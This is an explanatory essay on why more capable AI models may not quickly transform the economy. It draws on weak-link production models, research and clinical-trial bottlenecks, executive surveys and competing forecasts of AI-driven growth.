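More capable models don't have to transform the economy, at least not soon, because most production combines many kinds of work, and the work AI can't do limits total output. AI has also advanced fastest on tasks whose results a computer can check, which make up only part of the economy. Growth could become explosive if AI and robots took over nearly all the remaining work, but better models alone don't guarantee that.

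### Tasks that are easy to check

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Narrow capabilities probably extend to other work with easily checked results, such as coding and mathematics. The feedback loop between AI and AI research requires only narrow capabilities, so AI research could accelerate while the economy hardly changed.

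Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows by 10% a year and each 1% gain raises broad capabilities by 0.5%. Broad capabilities then grow by 5% a year. If efficiency growth doubles to 20%, but each 1% gain raises broad capabilities by only 0.2%, they grow by 4% a year. This could happen if better algorithms were enough for models to surpass people at optimising code, but other skills also required data that nobody had collected.

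Narrow capabilities can get far ahead, as they have in mathematics. In October 2026, according to Retraction Watch, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released computer-checked proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of efficient calculation that researchers had been trying to prove since the late 1970s.

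Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. A low success rate does little harm when software can check a proof, but it would make a model useless for business decisions whose results take years to appear. Recent models have done much worse on work that a person has to judge, such as METR's request for new evaluations and the tasks from Epoch AI's own work.

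Narrow progress could still spread to other work. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to raise benchmark scores might discover how to make models learn from very few examples while in use. Such models could then pick up the less well-defined skills of an ordinary job.

### Weak links

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones compares production to a chain in which making 17 of 20 links infinitely strong may achieve little. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 because of a brittle rubber seal, no matter how well its other parts worked.

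Suppose an economy needs two kinds of work, A and B, in equal measure, and the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is 0.5. Output then follows the same formula as research effort did with labour and experiment compute:

2AB/(A + B).

So if AI makes half of all work free and the other half is unchanged, output at most doubles.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive a more general result. If AI provides unlimited amounts of work that now accounts for a share s of the economy, output rises by a factor of

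(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

The table shows output as a multiple of its present level.

| Work that AI makes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive labour (a third) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of all work | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% of all work | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, at which replacing all cognitive labour would raise output by only 19%. They base this on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, a measure they argue can't be lower than σ. One review puts the average estimate at 0.3, but some recent estimates reach 0.7. If σ were 0.7, the same change would raise output 2.6-fold.

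Computers provide further evidence that σ is below 1. Their share of US business income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power has become vastly more plentiful. If computers could easily replace other inputs, that share should have grown as they became cheaper.

The table understates the potential gain because it holds the remaining work constant. If people released from the free half of the economy moved to the other half and doubled its output, total output would be double the table's figures, reaching 2.7 times its present level with σ at 0.3 and four times with σ at 0.5. This gain would take time, because a translator, for example, would have to retrain to become an electrician.

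Jones and Tonetti estimate how quickly growth might change by simulating an economy in which automation also speeds up the search for new ideas. If machines keep improving at the rate they have across American business, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, annual growth nears 10% by 2040. Jones's slides from May 2026 give a growth rate of 13% for the same scenario.

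In this faster scenario, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy can have infinite income, so the result means only that nothing else in the model stops growth from accelerating.

### Laboratories and clinical trials

Benjamin Jones applies similar reasoning to science. In an earlier study of hundreds of research fields, he and a co-author found that bottlenecks in the typical field were about as strong as in the formula 2AB/(A + B).

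Suppose machines and other non-labour inputs account for a third of research spending, as they roughly do in the United States. If AI made all the tasks these inputs perform infinitely productive, research would become 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do only half of those tasks, because the rest need equipment such as particle accelerators, research would become 1.44 times as fast.

Taking over human tasks makes a much larger difference. If infinitely productive machines also did a quarter of researchers' present work, progress could be up to four times as fast, and if they did 90% of it, up to 225 times as fast. AI would have to take over about half of the human tasks before progress could be ten times as fast, however well it did them.

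More capable models could speed up pure mathematics enormously because it consists almost entirely of thinking, but drug development depends much more on experiments. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, and in September 2026 treated the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that usually precedes approval. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

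A more intelligent model can't shorten that wait much, because doctors have to observe how patients respond over time. If finding a drug took four years and testing it took eight, instant discovery would cut the total from 12 years to eight, making development only 1.5 times as fast. AI could help more by choosing better drugs, so that fewer trials failed.

Bottlenecks reappear in the wider economy because rapid progress in one field can't fully compensate for slow progress in another. Better software, for example, doesn't make up for a shortage of housing. Benjamin Jones therefore argues that AI must overcome bottlenecks in a large share of research fields to transform the economy.

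### The sceptical case of 2023

Arjun Ramani, a journalist at *The Economist*, and Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, argued in *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (The Gradient, 2023) that AI has to improve every essential part of the economy to transform it. If writing became a hundred times faster but construction stayed the same, they argued, output might only double. They added that robots lagged far behind language models and that much expertise existed only in people's heads.

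Laws and politics could also delay the use of technology that already works. London Underground drivers earned nearly twice the national median wage, although the technology to automate some or all of their work had existed for decades.

Several of Ramani and Wang's technical points are now out of date. They quoted a warning that another tenfold increase in computing power would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and was impractical, but the largest technology companies now spend that much in a year. They also cited a forecast that high-quality text might run out by 2026, but models have kept improving, partly because developers now use synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

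They quoted a similar judgement that massive effort had failed to produce AI drivers. By November 2026, Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, according to *Fortune*. That month California barred them from freeways after several drove into a section closed for construction, which suggests that unusual situations remain a problem.

Their economic points have held up better. Ramani and Wang noted that demand for radiologists had grown even though the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised in 2016 that people stop training them. Charles Jones reports that there are now more radiologists than in 2016, and that they earn more. Radiologists do more than read scans, so automating part of their work can make the rest more valuable.

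Ramani has since co-authored a paper with Cunningham on recursive self-improvement. The paper treats near-term acceleration as more likely in narrow capabilities than in broad ones, so Ramani's earlier concern about bottlenecks remains relevant.

### Output and productivity so far

AI's measured effect on output is still small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and co-authors. Nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their company's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise output by 0.8% and productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point of extra productivity growth a year.

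The survey is weak evidence about the newest models because companies had much less capable ones for most of the period it covers. The technical workers METR surveyed in 2026 said AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Both surveys could be accurate, since technical work is only part of what most companies do and faster coding may not change the rest.

Economists' forecasts for the next decade vary widely. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's assumptions and calculated 0.7 points. Over ten years, AI would raise productivity by at most about 1% under Acemoglu's estimate and by about 7% under theirs.

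Output statistics also miss some of AI's benefits. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues used online experiments to measure how much people would need to be paid to give up AI chatbots. They estimated that the benefit to users is substantially larger than the chatbot companies' revenue.

### Automating the remaining work

AI may eventually be able to do the work it can't do today. In Jones and Tonetti's model, companies automate a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. As machines make the rest of the economy more productive, wages for the remaining work rise, so automating it becomes more profitable. Many of the remaining tasks, such as rewiring a house, need robots as well as software, and high wages for those tasks would make capable robots more profitable to build.

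Automating new tasks has mattered a great deal in the past. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the productivity growth of American businesses between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87% lower if they had automated no further tasks after 1950. The figure is rough, partly because the economists asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated and when, a method they call "heroic".

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes conditions under which automation keeps spreading until machines do all the work. But the economy reaches full automation only in the limit, so the result doesn't imply a date for it. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation sooner than Jones does and predicts annual growth of at least 30% by 2040.

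However, profit can't remove every obstacle. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that AI won't create more land or natural resources, and that organisations and politics take time to adapt. People may also prefer a human kindergarten teacher or athlete even if a machine could do the job.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, if a few essential tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which the model assumes is 0.5% a year. In the slower of their scenarios, incomes follow almost the same path for 75 years whether or not automation is ever complete, so we can't tell from present growth figures whether it will be.

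### How much change counts as transformative

Benjamin Jones defines transformative AI as AI that makes progress ten times as fast, because the Industrial Revolution raised economic growth by a factor of 10 to 20. An economy that grows by 2% a year would instead grow by about 20%. In Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, growth is still far below that rate in 2075, while in their faster one it reaches that rate between 2040 and 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

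A much smaller acceleration could still change society profoundly over a longer period. If productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards after 150 years would be about 47 times as high as today, instead of about 15 times. Benjamin Jones calls AI with an effect of this size "economically meaningful" rather than transformative. But it would count as transformative under a definition that requires as much change as the Industrial Revolution brought, over any length of time.

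Other definitions of transformative AI don't depend on economic output. Conversable Economist suggests that several more decades of healthy life could matter more to people than faster growth. Charles Jones warns that weak links delay AI's benefits but not its harms, because breaking a single link can disable the whole chain. AI that excelled only at software could therefore help attackers cripple systems that everybody depends on. Dafoe's early definition also counts radical changes in power, so narrow capabilities might be enough to make AI transformative.
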